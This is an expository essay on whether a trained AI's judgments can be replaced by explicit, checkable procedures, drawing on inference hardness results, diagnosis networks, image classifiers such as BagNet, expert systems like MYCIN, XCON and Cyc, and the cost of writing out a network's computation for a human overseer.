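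The proofs concern the *permanent* of an n-by-n table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row without using any column twice gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Anthropic's paper proves that circuits for the permanent need at least 2^(k(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant k, which exceeds every polynomial in n once n is large enough.

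The permanent of an n × n matrix can be computed by exact inference in a Bayesian network. The network has one variable for each row, whose value is a column chosen at random with the probabilities listed in that row. For every pair of rows, it also has a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" when the two chosen columns differ. The probability that all these variables are "yes" is the permanent. Each row must add up to 1, but rescaling a row only multiplies the permanent by a known factor. The network's size is polynomial in n, so polynomial-size circuits for exact inference in every network would yield polynomial-size circuits for the permanent. If VP ≠ VNP, as is conjectured, such circuits do not exist.

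Unlike Cooper's theorem, this result does not depend on P and NP being different. But its lower bound on cost is much weaker than exponential. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the bound for n = 600 is about 670,000 operations, while the full sum has 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ terms. The construction also uses many-valued variables instead of noisy-OR findings, so by itself it gives no bound for networks like QMR-DT.

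The proofs also don't settle whether P equals NP, because a program that manipulates the individual bits of its numbers could avoid the limit on algebraic circuits. If bit operations made exact inference fast for every network, P would equal NP. Gil (2026) notes in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that these operations help with many problems, but that it is unclear how they would help with the permanent.

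### When a simple sum gives the right answer

A trained classifier goes from findings to a diagnosis without listing combinations of diseases. The simplest kind gives each finding a fixed weight for each disease and adds up the weights to get the disease's *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the disease is present and the probability that it is absent. The sum is exact if the findings are independent of each other both in patients who have the disease and in patients who don't. Each finding then multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

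In a noisy-OR network, an absent finding always has a fixed weight, regardless of the other diseases. If the patient has no fever, the odds of disease A fall from 1/9 to 1/90, because A fails to cause fever one time in ten. A present finding also has a fixed weight if only one disease in the network can cause it.

The sum fails when more than one disease can explain the same finding. With fever alone, the probability of A is 46%. If the patient also has the rash, which only B can cause, B is certain, and because B could also explain the fever, the probability of A falls to 17%. In a patient without fever, the rash doesn't change the probability of A. The rash would need a negative weight in the first patient and a weight of zero in the second, so no fixed weight is right for both. A deep network could learn this interaction.

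### Accuracy on real patients

Heckerman and Shwe measured how much these interactions matter. They used 20 of the conference cases, whose true diagnoses came from autopsies, to compare the full noisy-OR model with two simpler models that used the same medical probabilities. The *simple Bayes* model assumes that each patient has exactly one disease. The *multimembership Bayes* model evaluates each disease separately by multiplying fixed ratios, as in the sum of weights, and is equivalent to one of the ways the expert system MYCIN combined evidence.

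The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall. Multimembership Bayes greatly overestimated the probabilities because finding one disease that explained the findings did not make other diseases less likely. In one patient with four disorders, it gave 43 of the top 50 diseases a probability above 50%, while the noisy-OR model gave only five. Simple Bayes tended to underestimate the probabilities, although it did better than the noisy-OR model in some patients with a single disease.

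The simpler models took less than a second per case. Exact calculation was not feasible for the noisy-OR model, so Heckerman and Shwe estimated its probabilities by random sampling, which took up to three hours. In three cases, the true diagnosis still ranked 74th, 116th and 212th. This may be partly because the most probable diagnosis given the available findings is sometimes not what the patient has. More exact calculation would not correct a model whose assumptions or probabilities are wrong.

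The study shows that a sum of weights can be badly wrong when the weights ignore competition between diseases. Neither simple model learned from patients, so the study doesn't measure how well a trained classifier would do.

Jaakkola and Jordan kept the sum but adjusted its weights for each patient. Their *variational* method handles some present findings exactly and replaces the others with a simpler formula that never gives too low a probability. Each finding in the formula adds a separate amount to each disease's log-odds, and the program chooses the amounts that make the formula as accurate as possible for the patient. The method took 0.29 seconds per case. A doctor would have had to consider the top 30 diseases on its list to include the 20 most probable, compared with the top 70 from a sampling method that ran for about nine seconds.

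Jaakkola and Jordan could make this comparison in only 24 of the 48 cases. They lacked exact answers for most cases, so they used long sampling runs instead and kept the cases where two independent runs both gave plausible results.

The method can also calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease's probability, which an overseer could use without trusting the estimate. Across all 48 cases, about a third of these ranges were narrow, but nearly half were so wide that they gave no information. Rounding errors in Quickscore, which did the exact part of the calculation, seem to have caused many of the failures.

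### From hard inference to explaining a diagnosis

The hardness theorems do not rule out a feasible explicit substitute for a classifier's diagnosis, because they concern exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks, a problem the classifier does not solve either. If small trained networks could give exact probabilities for every Bayesian network, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, which most theorists doubt. A medical classifier only has to give good answers for the patients it meets, in one field of medicine. Comparing its speed with the time needed for exact inference in arbitrary networks holds the explicit method to a much higher standard.

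Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that accepting approximate answers is not enough by itself to make Bayesian calculation tractable. They were writing about theories in which the brain performs such calculations. Their example is finding the *most probable explanation*, the most probable combination of hypotheses given the observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum. They argue that approximate methods run fast and perform well only on a restricted range of inputs. The restriction removes the intractability, so an exact method may also be fast on those inputs, for example when the treewidth is small.

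By the same argument, if the classifier diagnoses real patients well, those patients probably have some regularity that makes them easier to diagnose than the worst case, such as few diseases at once or findings that point to only a few causes. An explicit method could exploit the same regularity if someone could identify it. Quickscore, for example, exploits the noisy-OR rule and the small number of present findings. But a classifier can learn a regularity that nobody has described, and the theorems do not determine how often that happens.

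An overseer may also need less than a full set of probabilities. Suppose a classifier diagnoses diseases A and B together, and a doctor suspects C instead. In QMR-DT, the overseer can multiply the prior probabilities for each hypothesis by the chance that it would produce the patient's findings, then compare the two results. With about 600 diseases and 40,000 links, this takes fewer than 41,000 multiplications per hypothesis, and far fewer for most patients. The sum over all 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of diseases is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels out. The comparison would show which hypothesis fits better under the network's assumptions, but not whether some other combination fits better than both.

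## Recognising images with hand-written rules

QMR-DT started from thousands of stated links between diseases and findings. Nobody has a comparable list for images. People recognise a handwritten 7 or a cat immediately, but find it hard to state a rule that picks out the same images.

### Rules for a 7 and for a dog's head

Suppose a program receives a handwritten digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A simple rule for "7" might require dark pixels along rows 5 and 6, for the top stroke, and along a diagonal from the upper right to the lower left. If the writer places the digit three rows lower, rows 5 and 6 are blank and the rule fails. If "dark" means a brightness below 128, a photograph of dimly lit paper is dark everywhere. Comparing each pixel with its neighbours fixes that, but then the edge of a shadow can look like a stroke. If a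 thumb covers the top stroke, the rest looks like a 1, and a looser rule that accepts half a top stroke will also accept many 1s.

The program could try the rule in every position. Allowing five pixels of movement in each direction gives 11 × 11 = 121 versions. Ten sizes, ten slants and ten stroke widths raise the number to 121,000, and every further kind of variation multiplies it again. The number of versions therefore grows exponentially with the number of kinds of variation, which take the place of turns in the original argument. But a program can avoid much of this growth by centring the digit in the grid, then rescaling and straightening it. Each correction adds to the computation instead of multiplying it. The covered stroke is harder to handle because no correction can restore it.

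Rules for recognising a cat are harder to write because their terms need rules of their own. "Two pointed ears" requires a definition of an ear that works from every angle, and foxes have pointed ears too. In a 2012 contest to tell dog breeds apart, a University of Jena team used a hand-written rule to find dogs' heads, according to ImageNet's results page. The program looked for three circles that form a triangle, as two eyes and a nose do. It found a large fraction of the heads but failed with dark fur, in bad light and when the head was outside the picture. The team used the rule only to choose where to look, and a trained classifier identified the breed.

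### The curse of dimensionality

A common explanation for such failures is that there are too many possible images. If an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a table divides each number's range into steps of 0.1, the table has 10ᵈ cells. Two numbers need 100 cells and ten need 10 billion. This growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. A 28-by-28 image has 784 numbers, and even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images.

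The number of possible images does not by itself make a problem hard, just as the number of lines of play does not make nim hard. The rule "more than half the pixels are black" sorts all 10²³⁶ images into two groups, and a program can apply it to any one of them by checking its 784 pixels. The curse matters when nobody knows such a rule and a program has to work out the answer from examples.

Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, determined in 1982 how many examples this takes. The task is to estimate an unknown function of d numbers, such as the probability that an image shows a 7. All that anyone knows about the function is that it is smooth, meaning that it can be differentiated p times. With n examples, the best error that any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to

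n^(−p/(2p + d))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d/p) times as many examples. The last column below assumes p = 2.

| Numbers per input (d) | Table cells at step 0.1 | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 100 | 8 times |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 128 times |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹⁸ times |

This limit applies to neural networks as much as to tables, because no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. It therefore gives no reason to think that learning is more efficient than writing rules. But networks learn to read digits from far fewer than 10¹¹⁸ examples, so images of digits, like the cases of real patients, must have some further structure that makes them easier than the worst case.

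### Locality, composition and shared parts

*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) analyses one such structure, in which a function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. With eight inputs, four small functions take two inputs each, two more take the outputs of those four, and a last one gives the answer. The whole function is *local* because each small function takes only two numbers, and *compositional* because later functions work on the outputs of earlier ones. In an image, edges might combine into strokes and strokes into digits.

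A network with a single layer of units needs about ε^(−n/m) units to guarantee an error of at most ε for any function of n inputs with smoothness m. If the function has the tree structure and the network is arranged the same way, about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m) units are enough, because the tree contains n − 1 small functions of two inputs and each needs about ε^(−2/m) units. The small functions are smooth, so an error in one does not grow much as it passes through the next. With 784 inputs, m = 2 and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 10³⁹² units without the structure and 7,830 with it, leaving out constant factors.

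Image networks also use the same small detector at every position. A 3-by-3 detector has 676 positions on a 28-by-28 grid, so sharing it means learning nine weights instead of 6,084. Sharing also removes much of the trouble with shifted digits. But Poggio and colleagues attribute the exponential saving to locality, which means that each unit receives only a small part of the image. They trained two networks with local connections on small colour photographs, one with shared detectors and one without. Both did significantly better than networks in which every unit received the whole image.

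The theorems concern the number of units, not the number of training examples, and they assume a tree structure that real images may not have. Separately, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* that patches of natural images vary in only about a tenth as many dimensions as they have pixel values. A 6-by-6 colour patch has 108 values but would vary in only about 11 dimensions. If Stone's formula held with 11 dimensions instead of 108, halving the error would take about 180 times as many examples rather than 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many.

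Building a judgment from small functions would help an overseer as well as a network. A binary tree over 784 pixels has 783 of these functions, so someone who could check each one could check the whole judgment in 783 steps. But a trained network's intermediate results may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

### What the 2012 ImageNet contest compared

Both sides in the best-known contest in image recognition relied on learning, although it is often described as a victory of learning over hand-written rules. From 2010, the annual ImageNet challenge gave every team the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, drawn from a labelled collection of more than 14 million. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, calls 2012 a turning point. That year AlexNet,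 a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on raw pixels, had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data, compared with 26.2% for the next team.

The strongest entries that lost to AlexNet started from hand-designed features. The most common, SIFT, summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point. They computed these summaries all over the image and combined them into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector. A trained classifier then gave each number a weight for each category. The University of Oxford's lists had about 270,000 numbers, so with 1,000 categories its classifier had about 270 million learned weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

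The contest therefore measured what a program gains by learning its features as well as its weights. In its slides on the results, the Oxford VGG team noted that adding more ready-made features or longer lists no longer helped much. The team's basic system finished 1.1 percentage points behind the best system with ready-made features, which was 9.8 points behind AlexNet.

### Image recognition in 2026

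The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest. Researchers still use its images, but faults in the labels now account for many of the apparent errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the images show objects from several categories.

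EVA-02, a network trained for this task, is right on its first guess for 91.4% of images when scored against the corrected labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that is no longer OpenAI's latest, reaches 77.6%. All ten models tested do worse on toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects. EVA-02's accuracy falls to 58% when it is given only a tight crop around each object, partly because many of the crops are tiny and partly because it relies on the surroundings.

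EVA-02 also appears to have learned some of its labellers' mistakes. On single-object images whose original label was wrong, its answer matches the corrected label 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4, although it is far more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the rest.

The relabelling shows how hard it is even to define a category in writing. Seven trained annotators began with guidelines based on earlier studies of the data set's faults, and had to keep revising them as new cases came up. They had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and a face in a mirror as a face. The team replaced an instruction to label every visible object because the answer depended on how hard each person looked.

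People can still check many of a model's answers without a written definition. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators re-examined difficult images where GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs. In about half of these cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces *BagNet*, a classifier whose final step is simple enough to check. BagNet takes small square patches from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A network scores each patch for all 1,000 categories without using the rest of the image, and the program then averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. The table gives the share of images for which the right category was among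 five guesses. The figure for the smallest patches comes from Thiry and colleagues.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image's area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 0.16% | 70.0% |
| 17 × 17 | 0.58% | 80.5% |
| 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet is about as accurate as AlexNet. This is a counterexample to the claim that making a visual judgment explicit must take exponentially many steps. BagNet sums the evidence for each category over the patches, and a 33-pixel patch has only 36,864 possible positions in the image, so each sum has at most that many terms. BagNet is only about four times slower than a standard network of similar design (155 images per second against 570).

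The sum also shows when BagNet classifies an image for bad reasons. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for photographs. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture also contained green cucumber. Because BagNet only adds up evidence, it would score five loose wheels higher as a bicycle than an actual bicycle.

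Ordinary networks also do this to some degree. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept local textures but destroyed overall shapes, the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. More accurate networks depended more on how distant parts of the image fit together. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that many standard classifiers also average local scores at the end. But a local score in those networks can depend on much of the image, so an overseer cannot trace it to one patch.

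On some tasks the restriction barely reduces performance. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides chest X-rays into 64 patches and averages the patches' scores for each of 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs. The program scored an image with a given finding above one without it 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the same kind of network given the whole X-ray. Yet in just over half of the cases, the point with the strongest evidence lay outside the area that radiologists had marked. Either the program had used something other than the disease itself, or the disease had visible effects elsewhere.

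In all these systems, only the addition is explicit. A trained network still scores each patch, and a table could not replace it, since even a 9-by-9 patch in pure black and white has 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴, possible patterns. Thiry and colleagues tried a more transparent method, which compares each patch with 2,048 patches taken at random from training images, picks out the most similar ones, and adds up learned weights. It reached 57.6% accuracy when allowed five guesses per image, compared with 44.7% for a fixed mathematical description of the image with learned weights, but was still well below BagNet.

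### Classifying through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to make the evidence for its predictions readable. One part scores named concepts, such as "has red wing" or "long beak", and another part predicts the species of bird from those scores alone. If the second part is a weighted sum of 100 concept scores, it needs only 100 multiplications per species. A person can also check by eye whether the wing is red, and correct the score if it is wrong.

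*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that these models are often less accurate than networks without the restriction. Some developers have added unnamed units that carry further information to the final step, but then the named concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. The paper instead trains the final step, which still receives only the concepts, to imitate a stronger, opaque model.

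Even without unnamed units, information can leak through the scores. If the model can answer "has red wing" with 0.73 or 0.78, the difference can give the final step information about the species that has nothing to do with wings. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined such models on a standard set of bird photographs and estimated that the concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 37%. Models that score higher may be using information that the concept names do not express. An overseer can check for this by covering part of the bird, as the audit does. If the score for "has red wing" stays high when the wing is hidden, the model must be basing it on something other than the wing.

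## Expert systems and the Cyc project

Specialists can state many of the rules of medicine or engineering, whereas few people can write a rule that picks out pictures of cats. From the mid-1960s, researchers interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned into programs called *expert systems*. An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of explicit statements, and a separate program, the *inference engine*, applies them to each case. If the statements are good enough, the system is an explicit substitute for the specialist's judgment.

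### A MYCIN rule and a chain of rules

MYCIN, which a Stanford University team began building in the early 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Most of its knowledge took the form of *production rules*, which state what to conclude if certain conditions hold. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints rule 36:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a standard stain turns it pink instead of purple),
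- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen),
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's factor. If a doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but gives "anaerobic" only 0.5, the conclusion's certainty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

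Rules form a chain when one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. MYCIN mostly uses *backward chaining*, which starts from the goal and looks for rules that could establish it. In one of van Melle's examples, the goal is to find out which organisms need treatment:

1. Under rule 90, an organism needs treatment if it is causing significant disease and some other conditions hold.
2. Rule 32 gives strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism is not a contaminant.
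3. Rule 39 gives weak evidence (0.4) of contamination if the sample is blood, the organism is gram-positive and the laboratory added an enzyme called penicillinase.
4. MYCIN therefore asks the doctor whether the laboratory added penicillinase.

When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule behind it. In one example, typing WHY three times brings up rules 39, 32 and 90 in turn. These are the rules MYCIN is actually applying, whereas a chess master's explanation of a move may leave out the real reason for it. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team chose rules partly because the doctors who supplied the medical knowledge could follow and criticise such chains.

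### A blinded comparison with specialists

MYCIN had almost 500 rules by 1978. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis, using written summaries of what doctors knew before treatment began. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same cases. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

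| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases where treatment missed the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to show that it was better. Still, the test shows that a few hundred explicit rules could match specialists on a narrow but difficult task. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN didn't win a majority, four of the eight judges would have prescribed the same drug as MYCIN.

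MYCIN reached this level without the exact probability calculation that takes so much computation in QMR-DT. But its rules replaced only the reasoning that came after a doctor had examined each patient, a laboratory had analyzed the samples, and someone had written the results down in words.

### How XCON avoided an exponential search

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers assemble their own computers from hundreds of components, and many orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes R1, a rule-based program that completed these orders and worked out where each part should go. DEC later called it XCON.

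A typical order had about 90 components and took about 1,000 steps to configure, with an average of three possible paths at each step. That makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, sequences of choices. With enough rules, the program could recognise a correct next step every time and never had to undo one, although McDermott had expected it to try placements, test them and go back when they failed. In late 1979, with about 750 rules, it took an average of two and a half minutes of computing time per order.

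XCON is a counterexample to the claim that an explicit substitute for expert judgment has to search exponentially many cases. Its human-readable rules did the job that a learned policy does in a chess engine. This worked because XCON could always add components in an order that made backtracking unnecessary, but no such order is known for chess.

The rules also covered far more cases than anyone could list. DEC offered 420 components for this computer in 1979, and there are more than 10⁹³ ways to choose 90 different ones. Most of these selections would not make a sensible computer, but 750 rules are very few by comparison. Each rule described a type of situation that could arise in many customer orders.

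### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's prototype took three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, so handling special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

DEC then had six experts check the program's output for 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that DEC's human configurers did not work out at all. Problems were more common in regular use, with factory staff filing reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five categories, only two of which involved wrong or missing configuration rules, so the rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders.

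XCON kept growing after DEC took over its development. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) gives its size a few years later, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) gives the last figure in the table.

| Date | Rules | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite that removed redundant rules |
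| December 1980 | 850 | Incomplete orders, customers' special requests, floor plans |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | |

Building the version that passed DEC's test took less than one person-year. DEC set up a group of 12 to maintain and extend it, including three people to collect data on components and five to work on the program. Each of the five needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

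By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway reports that it was becoming harder to change. DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build an earlier expert system for chemistry, argued in 1977 that the main obstacle was getting knowledge out of experts and into the program. Researchers came to call this the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Better inference engines did not remove it. The Stanford team released MYCIN's engine without its medical rules, under the name EMYCIN, so that others could add rules for their own subjects. After building two systems this way, Bennett and Engelmore still describe the bottleneck as crucial in *Experience Using EMYCIN*.

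*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the Stanford team's methods, explains why the interviews were slow. The interviewer knows much less about the subject than the expert, and the words experts use with novices are probably not precise enough for expert-level work. The hardest stage comes first, when the two have to agree on the concepts the rules will use. They then repeat a cycle in which the expert proposes a rule, the interviewer encodes it and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken, and the expert tries new cases until the program makes another mistake.

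The Stanford team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, because they judged the strength of evidence by comparison. They also sometimes had to understand how MYCIN would use a rule, which the team had not expected.

Experts also leave things out without realising it. Knowledge that people use but can't readily state is called *tacit knowledge*. DEC's experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the task, so he wrote fixed procedures for those parts and later had to replace them with rules. He found that experts noticed what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. When they corrected one mistake, they often remembered several related rules that nobody had mentioned.

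DEC's experts could not list all their heuristics on request, but they could state many of the missing rules when prompted by a specific error. The original argument's premise that experts can't report their heuristics was therefore only partly true of them. An overseer might recover a good deal of tacit knowledge by using specific errors as prompts, but the method is slow and misses knowledge that matters only in cases nobody has tried.

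Even a complete set of rules may leave out the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules depend on unstated knowledge about how diseases work and how to conduct a diagnosis. Rule 36 links three observations to *Bacteroides* but omits the reason they go together. Some of the strategy is in the order of the conditions, which a doctor reading the rule would see only as a list. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the most widely used conditions generally come first, so that MYCIN can reject a rule early and skip unnecessary questions.

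### Cyc's attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems also failed badly outside their subjects. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to point out that a medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc to supply the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. His team planned to enter this knowledge by hand for about ten years, until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

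In a 2025 obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per assertion. The labour was nearly six times Lenat's estimate. There were 120 times as many assertions as the rules he had estimated, but the two are not really comparable, because an assertion can be a single simple fact. Cyc never reached the stage where reading could replace most of the manual work.

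Cyc's language can express statements about time, beliefs and other statements, but general methods of proof are very slow in a language this rich. Lenat's team therefore had to write down how to search the knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. They wrote special-purpose reasoning modules, eventually more than a thousand, each for one type of question. To establish that a spaniel is an animal, for example, a module can follow the links from spaniel to dog to mammal to animal and ignore millions of irrelevant assertions.

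Critics consider the project a failure. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that Cyc kept needing more knowledge and could not develop by itself. Liu found no evidence that four decades of work on the project had produced general intelligence, and said the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took it over in the 1990s, had made matters worse.

Lenat defended Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023. They argue that people should be able to trace an AI's conclusion through every step to its sources, as Cyc allows, and that language models cannot reliably provide such a trace. They propose combining the two. A language model could suggest new assertions for a system like Cyc, which could check the model's answers. The paper's evidence is a description of Cyc's design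 and some examples, which is much weaker than MYCIN's blinded test.

Lenat died on 31 August 2023, shortly after the paper appeared. Cycorp stayed in business, but outsiders still can't examine the full knowledge base. The company withdrew OpenCyc, a free version of part of the knowledge base, in 2017.

### Three costs and how they grow

The number of facts and rules is large, but nobody has shown that it grows exponentially with the size of the task. XCON grew more than sevenfold between 1980 and 1987, partly because DEC kept adding products and giving the program new jobs. This differs from exponential growth, where each component added to an order would multiply the number of rules needed. No theorem sets a minimum number of assertions for common sense. Cyc's 30 million show that the number is very large, and Lenat's forecast shows how hard it is to predict.

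The number of possible interactions among rules grows faster than the number of rules. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are 19 million. A computer can check that many pairs for contradictions, and EMYCIN reduced the work by comparing a new rule only with others that reach conclusions about the same thing. Some faults involve many rules at once, such as a situation that no rule covers. With 30 yes-or-no conditions there are about a billion possible situations, and each further condition doubles the number. No polynomial-time method is known for checking in general that at least one rule applies in every situation, so guaranteeing this may well take exponential time. XCON's maintainers relied on error reports from actual orders instead.

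The time needed to derive conclusions depends on what the rules can express. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 that if each rule only combines conditions with "and" to reach a single conclusion, a program can derive everything that follows in time proportional to the total length of the rules. Each rule has to fire only once. MYCIN similarly avoids repetition by storing every value it works out. Several branches of its reasoning may depend on whether an organism is a contaminant, but it investigates the question only once for each organism.

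Inference takes longer when the rules are more expressive. If conclusions can contain "or" and conditions can contain "not", a polynomial-time method for deciding what follows would also solve 3-SAT. Rules about relations between objects add many combinations to check. The rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" has three variables, so 1,000 people give a billion combinations, and each further variable multiplies that number by 1,000. For full first-order logic, which allows unrestricted statements about "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, however long it runs. Cyc's language is at least as expressive, which is why its special-purpose modules matter so much.

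In the original argument, the problem is exponential growth in the number of steps, but the bottleneck Feigenbaum described was mostly slow human work on a long list. More staff or better tools can speed up that work but make little difference to an exponential search.

### Language models as rule writers

Language models can now do some of the work of drafting an *ontology*, a formal description of the categories and relations in a subject, much like the framework that Cyc's staff built by hand. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues had models write ontologies from descriptions of what each one had to cover. The best combination of model and prompt produced drafts good enough for professional ontology engineers and clearly better than those of novices, although the quality varied and some mistakes were common.

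In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues had a language model read a description of a game and some records of play, then write a program that listed the legal moves and worked out their effects. The model also wrote formulas for scoring positions. A conventional search used this code to choose moves in ten games, four of them new. In nine of the ten, it did as well as or better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

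Both experiments began with written material that already contained most of what the model needed, and both used models that have since been surpassed. They show that language models can do much of the work of translating knowledge into formal rules. Neither tested whether a model can draw out what an expert has never put into words. A model could speed up McDermott's method by producing a draft for the expert to criticise, but the expert would still have to notice the mistakes.

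An overseer who does not trust the model also has to check what it writes. At one minute per rule, reading XCON's 6,200 rules would take about 100 hours. Reading 30 million assertions at the same speed would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, and would still not show how they interact. Game rules are easier to check because the overseer can run the program and compare its moves with records of real games, but most everyday knowledge has no such record.

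## Writing out or flattening a deep neural network

The strongest objection to the claim that explicit substitutes take exponentially many steps is that a trained network's weights already determine every step it takes. Anyone who has the weights can write out the whole computation, without having to draw rules out of a specialist as they would for an expert system. As with the chess network, the work grows only in proportion to the network's size.

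### The chess network by hand

Rating one move with the largest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ operations, double the earlier estimate of 21 billion, which counted only multiplications. A person who did one operation per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,900 years. Rating all 30 or so legal moves in a typical position would take 5,900 people 30 years.

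Even then, the written record would give nobody a reason to believe the verdict. One line might multiply 0.137 by −2.41 and add the result to a running total. Neither number represents a rook or a threat, and no single line helps a reader judge whether the move is good. A doctor can read MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* and disagree with it on medical grounds, but a chess player would find nothing about chess to dispute in a line of arithmetic.

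### A polynomial slowdown can still be too slow

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a more general form of the objection, based on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*. This thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever an AI does are both computations, so a version of the AI's computation in human steps should be at most polynomially longer.

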